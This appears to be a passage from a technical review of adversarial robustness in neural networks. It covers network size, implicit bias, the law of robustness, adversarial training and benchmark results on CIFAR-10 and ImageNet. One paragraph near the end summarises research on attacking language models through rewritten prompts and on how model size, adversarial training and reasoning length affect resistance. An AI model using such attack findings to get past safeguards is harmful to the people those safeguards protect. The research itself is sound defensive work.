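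A unit that averages several clusters can't tell them apart, so it is no longer enough to fit the cluster labels. But a network can fit these labels and still be fragile. The paper constructs one by giving each cluster a hidden unit whose weights sum the centres in its class, counting the cluster's own centre twice. This network identifies every cluster correctly but fails under an attack of order 1/√K. Training doesn't find this network because the implicit bias of gradient descent favours the robust solution here.

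### Changing the activation function

The polynomial ReLU of Min and Vidal needs no extra labels. For a degree p, a hidden unit with weights w outputs

(w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹ if w·x is positive, and 0 otherwise.

With p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, it is the ReLU's output multiplied by cos(θ)^(p − 1), where θ is the angle between w and x. A larger p therefore makes a unit respond much less to inputs far from the direction of w.

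The same factor changes how units turn during the first phase. Each centre now pulls on a unit with a strength proportional to the cosine raised to the power p − 1. In the example with cosines of 0.8 and 0.6, p = 3 gives pulls in the ratio 0.64 to 0.36. Their sum points closer to the first centre than the unit does, so the unit turns towards that centre and away from the average. At p = 2, the ratio is 0.8 to 0.6, so the sum points in the same direction as the unit, which doesn't turn. This is why the method needs p to be above 2.

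Comparing the total size of the weights gives the same threshold. An averaged unit has a cosine of only 1/√12 with each of 12 positive centres, so it needs weights of total size 12^(p/2) to output 1 on all of them. Separate units need a total of 12 for any p. Averaging therefore needs smaller weights at p = 1, the same size at p = 2, and larger weights at p = 3, where the total is 41.6. This calculation is new and compares only two kinds of network, but it suggests that a preference for small weights no longer harms robustness once p is above 2.

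In 2025, Min and Vidal proved that gradient flow with p above 2 finds a nearly optimal robust classifier from unaltered examples alone. If the noise has typical length α, then at some point in training the network is within about α² of the ideal network, which has one unit per cluster. At that point, it withstands attacks up to a radius of 0.707 minus a term of order α^(2/p) on almost all new inputs.

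The theorem has several conditions:

- The noise is small, the number of dimensions is at least of order 1/α², and each cluster supplies the same number of training examples, also at least of order 1/α².
- Training minimises the squared difference between output and label. The authors expect a similar result for the logistic loss but have not proved one.
- The initial weights are very small, and each unit's input and output weights start with the same length.
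- Every cluster has at least one unit of the right sign that starts out clearly closer in angle to its centre than to any other centre in that class.

Some of these conditions are far from normal practice. The required initial scale is of order α^(8K), or about 10⁻¹⁶⁰ for α = 0.1 and 20 clusters, ignoring constants. Random initial weights also violate the last condition, because in high dimensions a random vector is nearly perpendicular to every centre and so isn't clearly closest to any of them. When Min and Vidal tested random starts with five clusters per class in 1,000 dimensions, the network still approached the ideal one, but its units took longer to line up with the centres. The robust radius may also approach its limit slowly, since the term α^(2/p) is 0.22 for p = 3 and α = 0.1.

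### Depth, width and parametrisation

The main experiment in the 2025 paper compares networks on the data with 12 positive and 8 negative clusters in 2,000 dimensions. The baseline is a two-layer ReLU network with 200 hidden units and no bias terms, trained by stochastic gradient descent from small initial weights.

| Classifier | Nearly optimal robustness? |
|---|---|
| Two-layer ReLU network | No |
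| ReLU network with four layers | No |
| Network with tanh activation | No |
| Linear classifier (logistic regression) | No |
| Two-layer polynomial ReLU network, p = 3 | Yes |

Adding two layers did not help, and neither did replacing the ReLU with another standard activation. The two-layer polynomial network was nearly as robust as the Bayes classifier. This is one experiment with one choice of depth, so it doesn't rule out that some deep ReLU network would succeed. The two-layer ReLU network also had no bias terms, so it could not have represented the 20-unit solution with a bias of −0.293. That probably isn't why it failed, because Frei and colleagues' theorem covers networks with trained biases.

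A further experiment on the same kind of data shows that training can miss a robust classifier that the network can represent. Min and Vidal removed the division by ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹ from the polynomial network, so that each unit outputs the cube of w·x when w·x is positive. This doesn't change which functions the network can represent, because the output weights can absorb the missing factor. Both versions fitted all 20,000 training examples, but only the one with the division became robust. That version also failed to become robust when its initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 0.01.

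The cost of the weights offers a possible explanation for the first failure. Without the division, an averaged unit for 12 clusters costs 12^(p/(p + 1)) times as much as a unit for one cluster. That is 6.4 times at p = 3 and less than 12 times at every p, so averaging is always cheaper than using separate units. (This again is a new calculation, and it applies to long training with a classification loss, so it can only suggest why the experiment turned out as it did.)

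In these experiments, networks of the same size that could represent the same range of decision regions differed greatly in robustness. Both cubic networks had enough capacity to be robust, and their training determined whether they were.

Width can still matter because of where the units start. If each cluster needs a unit that starts closest to its centre, a network with 20 units will almost certainly leave some clusters without one. Even with 20 randomly directed positive units for 12 positive clusters, about two clusters would have none on average. With 100 positive units, as in a network of width 200, the chance that any positive cluster has none is about 0.2%. So a polynomial network may need many more units to learn the robust classifier than to represent it. Extra width does not help the plain ReLU in this way, because its units turn towards the average wherever they start.

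### How long the robust solution can take

Even when the implicit bias favours the most robust solution, gradient descent may approach it very slowly. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a ReLU network with two hidden units, trained on two points, a negative example at −1 and a positive example at 1. The most robust boundary is at 0, and gradient flow converges to it.

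With ordinary gradient descent, the distance from the boundary to 0 shrinks only like 1/ln t after t steps, except for initial weights that are perfectly balanced. Late in training, each unit is active at only one of the two points, and the range where it is active stops just short of the other point. The boundary then lies at

x* = (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂),

where w₁ and w₂ are the units' weights and b₁ and b₂ their bias terms. The numerator converges to a constant that depends on the initial weights. The denominator keeps growing, but each step adds an amount proportional to the loss on one of the points, which is itself shrinking, so the growth is logarithmic. To halve the boundary's distance from 0, we must roughly square the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

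Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, since the same slow dynamics can occur in part of the network. This argument is plausible but unproved. The result also concerns the last stage of convergence, and a boundary that is slightly off centre may be robust enough. The theorem for polynomial networks involves no such delay because it uses the squared loss, under which the weights stop growing once the outputs match the labels.

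### What adversarial training adds

The methods so far use only unaltered inputs. Adversarial training replaces each training input with its worst-case perturbation, so an averaged solution that fails under small attacks no longer has a low training loss.

Allen-Zhu and Li showed in *Feature Purification* (2020) that, on data they construct, ordinary gradient descent gives a two-layer ReLU network that is accurate but not robust, and adversarial training then makes it almost perfectly accurate under attack. They argue that a shortage of training examples can't explain why the original network was fragile, because the features it learned generalise to new data. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves a similar contrast between ordinary and adversarial training for a two-layer convolutional network on data made of image-like patches. Neither result covers perpendicular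 Gaussian clusters, so they don't show what adversarial training would do there.

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* cites several proofs that adversarial training achieves robustness for linear classifiers on Gaussian mixtures. One shows that adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks converges to the linear classifier with the largest margin on the training data, as ordinary training does.

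The most accurate classifier, the Bayes classifier, is not always the most robust one. On the clustered data it is nearly optimal under attack, but ordinary training fails to learn it. With correlated noise or unequal noise levels, the Bayes classifier can itself be fragile, and then ordinary training that does learn it will produce a fragile classifier.

The linear transformers described earlier are simplified transformers that learn each two-Gaussian task from examples in the prompt. Kumano proved in October 2026 that, with enough layers, the one that minimises the adversarial training loss comes within about 1/√T + 1/N of the lowest possible robust risk on a new task, ignoring constants, where T is the number of training tasks and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The prompt examples are unaltered, so the network needs no adversarial training on the new task.

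Whenever the directions that carry signal do not all have the same noise level, ordinary training of the same network leaves a gap that does not shrink, even with unlimited tasks and examples. The network learns to compute the Bayes weights Σ⁻¹μ instead of the robust weights (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ. Both networks have the same layers and can represent both rules, so capacity cannot explain the difference.

The next table gives accuracies from an experiment with 10-layer networks trained on 1,000 tasks. The data have 100 dimensions, 10 of which carry signal, each with its own noise level. The mean has length 1.96 and the ℓ2 adversary has radius 0.8.

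| Examples in prompt | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6% | 63.5% | 84.8% | 67.8% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 45.1% | 93.6% | 76.6% |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 45.1% | 94.0% | 77.6% |

The formula for the lowest robust risk gives a best possible accuracy under attack of about 77.8%, which the adversarially trained network nearly reaches. The ordinary network became more accurate but less robust with longer prompts, although its accuracy under attack varied by more than 10 percentage points between runs. It could have been even less robust, since the Bayes classifier for these data is 99.3% accurate without an attack but only about 5% accurate with one.

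The main theorem assumes that adversarial training finds the parameters with the lowest training loss, which gradient methods do not guarantee. Kumano proved that gradient flow reaches the robust solution only for two-layer networks, with data that has at most two noise levels and training that adjusts a single matrix in the last layer.

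## Does fitting noisy training data robustly take a larger network?

In high dimensions, a network that fits every training label, including the wrong ones, needs roughly one parameter for every coordinate of every training input for its output to change slowly as the input changes. This result is the strongest theoretical argument that robustness requires large networks. It does not apply to the best classifier for two overlapping Gaussians, because that classifier does not fit many of the noisy labels.

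### The law of robustness

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is its steepest slope between any two points:

Lip(f) = the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖.

Suppose we train a network to output the labels +1 and −1 and use the sign of the output as the class. If the network has Lipschitz constant L and outputs 1 at some input, an ℓ2 adversary must move that input by at least 1/L to change the class. A small L therefore guarantees robustness around every input that the network fits. But a network with a large L may still be robust, because its steepest slope may lie where there are no data.

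Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on this constant. Take n training examples with d coordinates each and labels between −1 and 1. Let v be the noise level, which is the average variance of the label once we know the input. No predictor has a mean squared error below v on new data. For a family of functions with p parameters, the following holds with high probability for every function in the family whose training error is at most v − a:

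Lip(f) ≥ (a/√v) √(nd/p), up to constant and logarithmic factors.

The main conditions are:

- The labels are noisy, so v is positive.
- The parameters are at most polynomially large in n and d, and the output changes smoothly with them.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with Lipschitz constant L rarely strays from its average by much more than L/√d.

Gaussian inputs satisfy the last condition if the noise variance is 1/d in each coordinate, so that inputs typically have length about 1. Mixtures of a few such Gaussians also satisfy it, so the law covers the two-Gaussian model after we divide the inputs by √d.

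A family with about n parameters can usually fit n labels, but the law then forces a Lipschitz constant of order √d. Keeping the constant bounded takes about nd parameters. Training a large network and compressing it into a small one does not avoid the bound, because only the size of the final network matters, apart from a logarithmic factor.

### Where the factor of nd comes from

Suppose the labels are coin flips, each 1 or −1, and we want to fit them exactly. Choose one function f with Lipschitz constant L before looking at the data. On most inputs, f stays close to its average. At least one of the two labels is 1 or more away from that average, so f reaches that label with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). With d = 784 and L = 5, the exact Gaussian bound is less than one in three million.

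About half the examples carry that label, so the probability that f fits all of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²), again ignoring constants. If the family contains N functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most N exp(−nd/L²), which is tiny unless ln N is at least about nd/L². A family with p bounded parameters is infinite, but every function in it is close to one of about exp(p) functions on a grid, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. Setting ln N ≈ p gives the law.

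For an approximate fit, Bubeck and Sellke show that a function's training error can fall below the noise level only if its outputs correlate with the random part of the labels. They then apply the same counting argument to that correlation.

The bound is nearly the best possible, because a function described by n(d + 1) numbers can fit every label with a bounded slope. The function is a sum of smooth bumps, one centered on each training input, with a height equal to the label and falling to zero at distance 1. High-dimensional inputs are usually more than 1 apart, so no bump reaches another training input.

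The limit on parameter size is necessary in general, because a single parameter of unlimited size could index all the functions we might need. Bubeck and Sellke use this idea to build a three-layer network, with a specially designed activation function, that does not obey the law.

Two-layer ReLU networks can't avoid the size requirement in this way. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved that a network with m hidden units has a Lipschitz constant of at least order a√(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor, however large its weights are. This nearly settles a 2021 conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj. Each ReLU unit bends the function along a hyperplane, and bends on different hyperplanes cannot cancel. A sharp bend therefore makes the function steep on at least one side, so a gently sloping function has only mild bends, even if its weights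 are enormous. The bound depends on the number of distinct bends, so redundant units do not weaken it.

### An example with numbers

As an example, a dataset the size of the MNIST training set has 60,000 examples with 784 coordinates each, but here the inputs are Gaussian and the labels are coin flips. For an exact fit, a and v are both 1.

| Parameters | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 60 thousand | 28 |
| 600 thousand | 8.9 |
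| 6 million | 2.8 |
| 47 million | 1.0 |

These figures leave out the constants, which matter a great deal at this size. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves the law with explicit constants and extends it to several other kinds of data. For the first row of the table, its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is at most 0.03. But any function that fits these labels must have a constant of about 1.4 or more, because opposite labels differ by 2 and typical inputs are 1.4 apart. With one parameter per example, Peter's bound would exceed this simpler one only when the inputs have more than about two million coordinates. Peter did not optimise the constants, so a sharper proof might give a stronger bound, but for now the law describes how the required network size scales and does not give a usable parameter count.

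Bubeck and Sellke nevertheless applied the formula to real images, in a discussion they call highly speculative. They guessed that MNIST behaves like data with 15 to 150 dimensions, so fitting it robustly would take 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they estimated 10 to 100 billion.

The factor d in the law depends on isoperimetry, an assumption that the inputs are concentrated. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption, and Peter reports that the bound then shrinks to order a√(n/p). The theorem then no longer requires d parameters per example.

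### Why a linear classifier is still best on two Gaussians

In the earlier example of two equally common Gaussian classes with noise variance 1 and ‖μ‖ = 1, the best prediction of the label from x is tanh(μ·x), whose sign is the optimal robust classifier. Its mean squared error equals the noise level, about 0.45 here. The law restricts only predictors whose error is below the noise level, so it does not apply to this one. The predictor has d parameters and a Lipschitz constant of 1, however many examples there are. As a classifier, it gets about 16% of the training labels wrong, as it should, because those labels are noise.

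The law's bound also looks less severe with a noise variance of 1. Undoing the division by √d turns √(nd/p) into √(n/p). With one parameter per example, the bound for an exact fit is about 0.7, ignoring constants, which is less than the slope of the best predictor, tanh(μ·x). Using nd parameters allows a much flatter function, but not necessarily a better classifier. The function made of bumps, for instance, is zero at almost every new input.

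A new calculation shows that extra parameters can protect the training inputs without lowering the robust risk on these data. It uses 784 coordinates and 60,000 training examples. The classifier gives every point within distance 5 of a training input that input's training label, and labels all other points as the optimal linear classifier would. It fits every training label, and no ℓ2 adversary with a radius below 5 can fool it on any training input. Storing the examples takes about 47 million numbers, compared with the linear classifier's 784 weights. However, new inputs almost never lie within 30 of a training input, so the changes practically never affect them. The robust risk at ε = 0.1 is still 0.184, the same as for the linear classifier.

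Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge that their law concerns training error and slope, and they call the link to robust risk on new data an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, work on this link for the squared error under attack. For a function with Lipschitz constant L and an ℓ2 radius ε, they show that

robust test error − robust training error ≥ v − (√(v − a) + Lε)².

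With a noise level of v = 0.45, an exact fit and Lε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.44. The test error can't fall below the noise level, while a flat function that fits the training labels has almost no training error even under attack, so making an interpolating function flatter raises the guaranteed gap. If the network has fitted the noise, robustness on the training set is a poor sign of robustness elsewhere.

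*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the law for classifiers. It uses the average distance from an input to the decision boundary instead of the slope of the network's output. The slope is a poor measure of the decision regions, because multiplying the output by 100 makes it steeper without changing any label. The result covers finite families of classifiers, where p is the logarithm of the family's size and is at least n. Under mild conditions, a classifier in the family that fits noisy labels has an average distance of at most order √(p/(nd)). A distance comparable to the length of the inputs again requires p ≈ nd.

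On a single Gaussian cloud, no useful classifier can reach such distances, however large it is. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a classifier gives each label to half the cloud, the average distance to its decision boundary is at most 0.8 noise standard deviations, or 0.8/√d after rescaling. A half-space achieves this bound. Only a classifier that gives nearly the whole cloud one label can do much better, for example by storing the exceptions in small balls. Larger distances are possible when the data form well-separated clusters, so the law for classifiers is more relevant there.

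### When fitting the noise does harm

Storing the noisy labels did no damage in 784 dimensions because an adversary could not move a new input onto a training input, but in low dimensions it often can. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) studies predicting a smooth function from noisy measurements, with inputs spread fairly evenly over a cube. If the model reproduces every measurement, the adversary can move an input to the noisiest training point within reach, where the prediction is badly wrong.

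Their Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the worst-case error of every interpolating method, whatever its size or training algorithm. The bound adds the average of the largest squared noise among the training points within the adversary's reach to the best possible error without interpolation. For Gaussian noise with variance 1, this largest value averages 1 if one point is within reach, 3.8 for ten points and 7.7 for a hundred. Collecting more data therefore makes an interpolating model less robust. Without an adversary, some interpolating methods learn as fast as any other method. A model that misses each training label by more than the typical noise avoids most of this added error.

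The effect depends strongly on the dimension. With 10 coordinates and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, the adversary can reach about one ten-millionth of the cube, so it typically takes around ten million examples before one falls in that region. The harm that Peng and Yang describe and the size requirement of Bubeck and Sellke are thus most noticeable on different kinds of data. Both disappear if the model does not fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could avoid the need for a large model.

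### More random features can raise the error under attack

In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) study the effect of enlarging an adversarially trained model. The inputs are Gaussian and the target is a linear function of the input plus noise. The model is a two-layer ReLU network with N hidden units whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the N output weights. The size of this random-features model can change without changing the input dimension.

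They derive an exact formula for the mean squared error under an ℓ2 attack when the number of hidden units N, the number of examples, and the number of coordinates all grow in proportion. Without an adversary, the error is lowest with infinitely many hidden units. Under attack, larger networks often have higher error. With three examples per coordinate and an attack radius of 1 or more, the error rises with N, peaks at an N larger than the number of examples, and then falls, but it stays above the error of a network with almost no units, which predicts 0 everywhere. With a weaker adversary of radius 0.1 and 100 or more examples per coordinate, the error rises over the whole range of N in one of their settings.

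Every network in this family can predict 0 by setting its output weights to 0, so good weights are available to the larger networks. They do worse because adversarial training on a finite dataset produces poor weights. A radius of 1 is also an extreme case. With noise variance 0.5, a direct calculation shows that always predicting 0 is within 0.1% of the lowest error any linear predictor achieves, so using the input barely helps. The results for the weak adversary are better evidence that extra units can do harm.

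Hassani and Javanmard see no conflict with the law of robustness, since a small model can have a gentle slope if it doesn't fit its training data perfectly. A model can also reach the size the law requires and still have a steep slope. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which random-features models are fragile at every size, while a related model that adjusts its first layer slightly becomes robust at about nd parameters.

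### Wider networks need stronger regularisation

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, separate two requirements for robust classification. The network must label the unaltered input correctly, and the label must not change under attack. They call the share of inputs whose label does not change, whether right or wrong, the perturbation stability.

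They trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with TRADES, a form of adversarial training in which a parameter λ sets how heavily the loss penalises changes in the network's output under attack. At λ = 6, making the network ten times as wide raised standard accuracy from 76.3% to 84.9% but lowered stability from 69.3% to 67.3%. The widest network was no more robust at this λ than a network half as wide. Wider networks needed a larger λ, and the next table shows each width at the λ that gave the highest robust accuracy.

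| Width | Best λ | Standard accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% |
| 5 | 12 | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% |

On this dataset, all three networks were almost equally stable after tuning, so width did not make their labels harder to change. The wider networks were more robust because they were more accurate. Width seems to have helped them tell the classes apart under a given amount of regularisation.

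Wu and colleagues explain the drop in stability with a theorem that if a network's weights stay close to their random starting values, the slope of the loss is at most of order √(mH) for width m and depth H. An upper bound that grows with width doesn't prove that the slope grows, but they did measure steeper slopes in wider networks during training. The two theorems are compatible because the law of robustness gives a lower bound, which falls with size. Large networks can be flat, but training doesn't necessarily produce flat ones.

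### When the robust rule is complicated

Robustness can also require more capacity without any label noise, if an easy but fragile feature is enough for standard accuracy while robust accuracy requires solving a harder problem. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, gives two examples. The simpler one is a case of the Bernoulli model of Schmidt and colleagues in which each coordinate matches the label with probability only 0.51. With 10,000 coordinates and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, a classifier that adds up the coordinates misclassifies essentially every input under attack. Rounding each coordinate to ±1 first undoes the attack and keeps the robust risk at 2.3%, the same as the standard risk.

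Nakkiran also proves that linear classifiers with weights of 0 or 1 must trade accuracy for robustness on these data. Using more coordinates averages out more of the noise but lets the adversary change the classifier's output more. The rounding classifier avoids this tradeoff, but the one that Tsipras and colleagues proved applies to every classifier.

Nakkiran's other example requires much more than rounding. As in Prach and Lampert's construction, one small coordinate reveals the label, and the adversary can erase it. A robust classifier must compute the label as a function g of the other coordinates, which form a string of bits. We can choose g to be as hard to compute as we like. If g depends only on whether two particular bits differ, a few hidden units are enough. If g is a typical random function, any classifier that does noticeably better than guessing takes time exponential in the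 number of bits.

In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022), Li, Jin and colleagues prove a similar result about the size of ReLU networks. Their data lie close to a grid with K values in each of d − 1 coordinates. The last coordinate is slightly above or below ½, depending on the label, and the labels follow an arbitrary pattern over the grid. Thresholding the last coordinate at ½ separates the classes perfectly, and points of different classes stay well apart because they belong to different grid positions. But even a very weak adversary can set the last coordinate to ½, so a robust network must store the label pattern.

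Each of the K^(d−1) grid points can have either of two labels, which gives far more patterns of labels than small networks can represent. For some patterns, therefore, every network with fewer than exponentially many parameters in d has a robust risk above a fixed constant. With K = 5, the grid has about 10 million points when d = 11 and about 10⁷⁰ when d = 101. The proof applies to any model family whose VC dimension is at most polynomial in its number of parameters.

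By contrast, robustly fitting a finite training set of n separated examples takes only about nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors. Li and colleagues conjecture that this difference explains why adversarially trained networks do well under attack on their training images and much worse on new ones. Their theorem shows that the required network size can be exponential, but it relies on labels with no pattern. With such labels, any learner would fail for lack of data even if the network were big enough, as in Prach and Lampert's construction.

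Real labels presumably have more structure, and the inputs may have fewer effective dimensions. Li and colleagues show that if the data lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface, the required network size is roughly exponential in k instead of d. They cite an estimate that handwritten digits have about 10 dimensions, and ordinary networks can easily be large enough for a requirement exponential in 10.

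## Do larger networks turn out more robust on real data?

Larger adversarially trained networks are usually more robust on photographs, but most of the progress since 2017 did not require larger networks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack has risen by about 30 percentage points since then, and a network smaller than the 2017 one can achieve 24 of those points.

### Small networks that stopped trying

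Mądry and colleagues trained a series of convolutional networks on MNIST digits against an ℓ∞ adversary with radius 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The smallest network had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 hidden units after that, and each larger network doubled all three numbers. On CIFAR-10, they compared a standard residual network with a version ten times as wide, using a radius of 8 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.

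Their main attack, projected gradient descent, changes the image in small steps that raise the network's loss, bringing it back within the allowed radius after each step. When they trained the smallest networks against this attack, the networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training made them accurate. Larger networks reached a lower loss under attack. The final MNIST network, 16 times as wide as the smallest, classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack. For the wide CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under the strongest attack.

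Mądry and colleagues blame the collapse on a lack of capacity. A new calculation suggests that this may be wrong for MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. One first-layer filter can output x − 0.3 for each pixel x and another x − 0.7, with negative results set to 0. The second layer can then subtract one from the other, which gives 0 for a black pixel and 0.4 for a white one, even if an adversary has changed each pixel by up to 0.3. Between the layers, the network keeps only the largest value in each block of four pixels, but the subtraction still works. So the smallest network can recover a clean image at half the resolution. Its remaining layers might not classify that image very well, but they could probably do much better than giving every image the same answer. If so, a robust classifier existed and training failed to find it.

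The attack used in training also mattered. At large radii, networks trained against a one-step attack learned to handle the narrow range of changes that attack produces, but had no robustness against projected gradient descent.

### Does size help without adversarial training?

Mądry and colleagues also found that larger networks resisted one-step attacks better after ordinary training, especially at small radii. Suggala and colleagues reproduced this with networks of increasing size on MNIST and CIFAR-10, again at small radii. Larger networks had a lower sum of standard risk and the extra risk from an attack under ordinary training, and lower standard risk under adversarial training.

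The paper explains both results by the margin condition, under which minimising robust risk over all classifiers also produces a Bayes classifier. A richer model family contains better approximations to a Bayes classifier, so both kinds of training should get closer to one.

This explains well why adversarial training becomes more accurate with size, but it explains less well why ordinary training would become more robust. When there is a gap between the classes, many classifiers are equally accurate and differ only inside the gap, where there are no data. Some of them put the boundary right next to the data. Nothing in ordinary training rules these out, and Suggala and colleagues make the same point elsewhere in their paper to argue that adversarial training is necessary.

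The public leaderboard RobustBench includes, as a reference, a large network trained in the ordinary way. It classifies 94.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but 0.0% under attack at the usual radius of 8/255. Size alone evidently doesn't protect a network against a strong attack.

### How much of the progress came from size?

RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. This accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack may exist. One entry's accuracy fell from 75.3% to 73.1% when evaluators used an attack suited to its design.

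Most entries are WideResNets, residual networks whose names give their depth and width. The following four show the progress on CIFAR-10. The middle two use a training loss from *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024). The last is from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Parameter counts are approximate.

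| Network | Parameters | Extra training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, 2017 method | 46 million | none | 44.0% |
| WideResNet-34-10, 2024 loss | 46 million | none | 57.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 2024 loss | 37 million | 20 million synthetic | 67.7% |
| WideResNet-94-16, current record | 365 million | 300 million synthetic | 73.7% |

Better training methods added 13 points with the same network and data. Synthetic images from an image generator then added almost 11 points, even though the network became slightly smaller. The last six points came from using a network ten times as large and 15 times as many synthetic images, so we can't tell from these entries how much each change contributed.

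Other entries come closer to a controlled comparison. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) used one million synthetic images for networks of several sizes, and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used 100 million.

| Network | Parameters | 1 million synthetic images | 100 million synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 56.7% | 58.5% |
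| WideResNet-28-10 | 37 million | 60.7% | 63.4% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 64.2% | 66.1% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 414 million | 64.6% | no entry |

Increasing network size from 11 to 267 million parameters raised robust accuracy by about 7.5 points with both the smaller and the larger image set. Using a hundred times as many images added only two or three points at each size, although the two papers also differ in other details of training. Increasing the size beyond 267 million parameters gave almost no further gain.

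Image quality mattered more than the number of images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) trained a WideResNet-28-10 on 20 million images from a better generator and reached 67.3%. That beats the WideResNet-70-16 above, which has seven times as many parameters and was trained on five times as many synthetic images.

Size also seems to help more when there are more data. In *LAS-AT* (2022), which used no extra images, making the network about six times as large raised robust accuracy from 56.3% to 57.6%. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), which did use extra images, a sevenfold increase in size raised it from 62.8% to 65.9%. That paper's largest network reached 57.1% when trained without the extra images, so the images added nearly nine points, far more than the increase in size did.

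### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effects of size and data more systematically. They trained eight WideResNets with between 6 and 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, at seven levels of image quality. With few exceptions, a network saw each image only once. They then fitted several formulas to the loss on test images, of which the simplest is

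loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. B and E depend on the quality of the images, and the loss combines errors with and without an attack.

With a fixed dataset, enlarging the network shrinks only the first term, so the loss cannot fall below B/D^β + E. This fits the small gain from 267 to 414 million parameters on the leaderboard. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger network must also train on fewer images, and beyond some size it does worse.

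With good synthetic images, the best network size grows as the 0.48th power of the computing budget and the best number of images as the 0.52nd power, so the two should grow at about the same rate. With the worst images, a related fitting method gave exponents of 0.73 and 0.27. More of the budget should then go into the network, because adding more poor images helps little.

To test the formulas, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters using the same amount of computing as the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and 70.7% robust accuracy. The smaller network trained on more images and reached 71.6%, so the record holder had been too large for the amount of computing it used. They also estimate that halving a network's size requires only about 10% more computing if the network trains on enough extra images to make up the difference.

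A larger network is generally more robust than a smaller one trained on the same data, though the gains shrink as networks grow. It often isn't more robust when both are trained with the same computing budget.

Their record of 73.7% took a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that approaching this limit would take about 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect images. With the exponent of 0.48, that much computation corresponds to a network with several trillion parameters, for photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. The details of an extrapolation across nearly nine orders of magnitude deserve little trust, but it suggests that making current networks robust by enlarging them would take a huge amount of computation.

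### Some attacks change what the picture shows

The 90% limit might reflect the test rather than the networks. Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. If people would label all the other images correctly, the team members' average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.5%.

They classed 727 images as invalid because too few labellers could confidently recognise the original class. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a picture of something else, and most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.5% and estimated human accuracy to 96.5%.

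Three labellers from the research team are a small and unrepresentative sample. The attack also targeted the network, so the figures don't show how well people would do against an attack designed to fool them. Still, Suggala and colleagues left open whether CIFAR-10 has a margin at the radius that experiments normally use, and this result suggests that it doesn't for a few percent of test images. Yang and colleagues found that differently labelled photographs are far apart, but an adversary can make a horse look like a different animal without reaching another photograph in the dataset.

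In April 2026, RobustBench still listed 73.7% as the record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and had no entries from 2025 or 2026. That could mean progress has stalled or researchers have moved on to other problems. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the best entry is from 2023 and reaches 42.7%.

Scale also improves robustness on larger photographs. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet for a billion-parameter network trained on a billion images. The network also resisted ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks better than earlier networks, although it was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. Network size and data increased together, so we can't tell from this result how much each contributed.

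An attacker can rewrite a language model's prompt freely, so there is no obvious equivalent of a small perturbation radius. Howe and colleagues (2024) compared models across roughly a thousandfold range of sizes and found that size alone did not reliably make them harder to attack. Larger models did gain more from adversarial training, and their resistance carried over better to new kinds of attack. But using more computation for an attack made it more successful against models of every size. Researchers at OpenAI later reported that reasoning models often resisted attacks better when they reasoned for longer, which takes more computation but not a larger network.

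### Do image networks reach the theoretical minimum?

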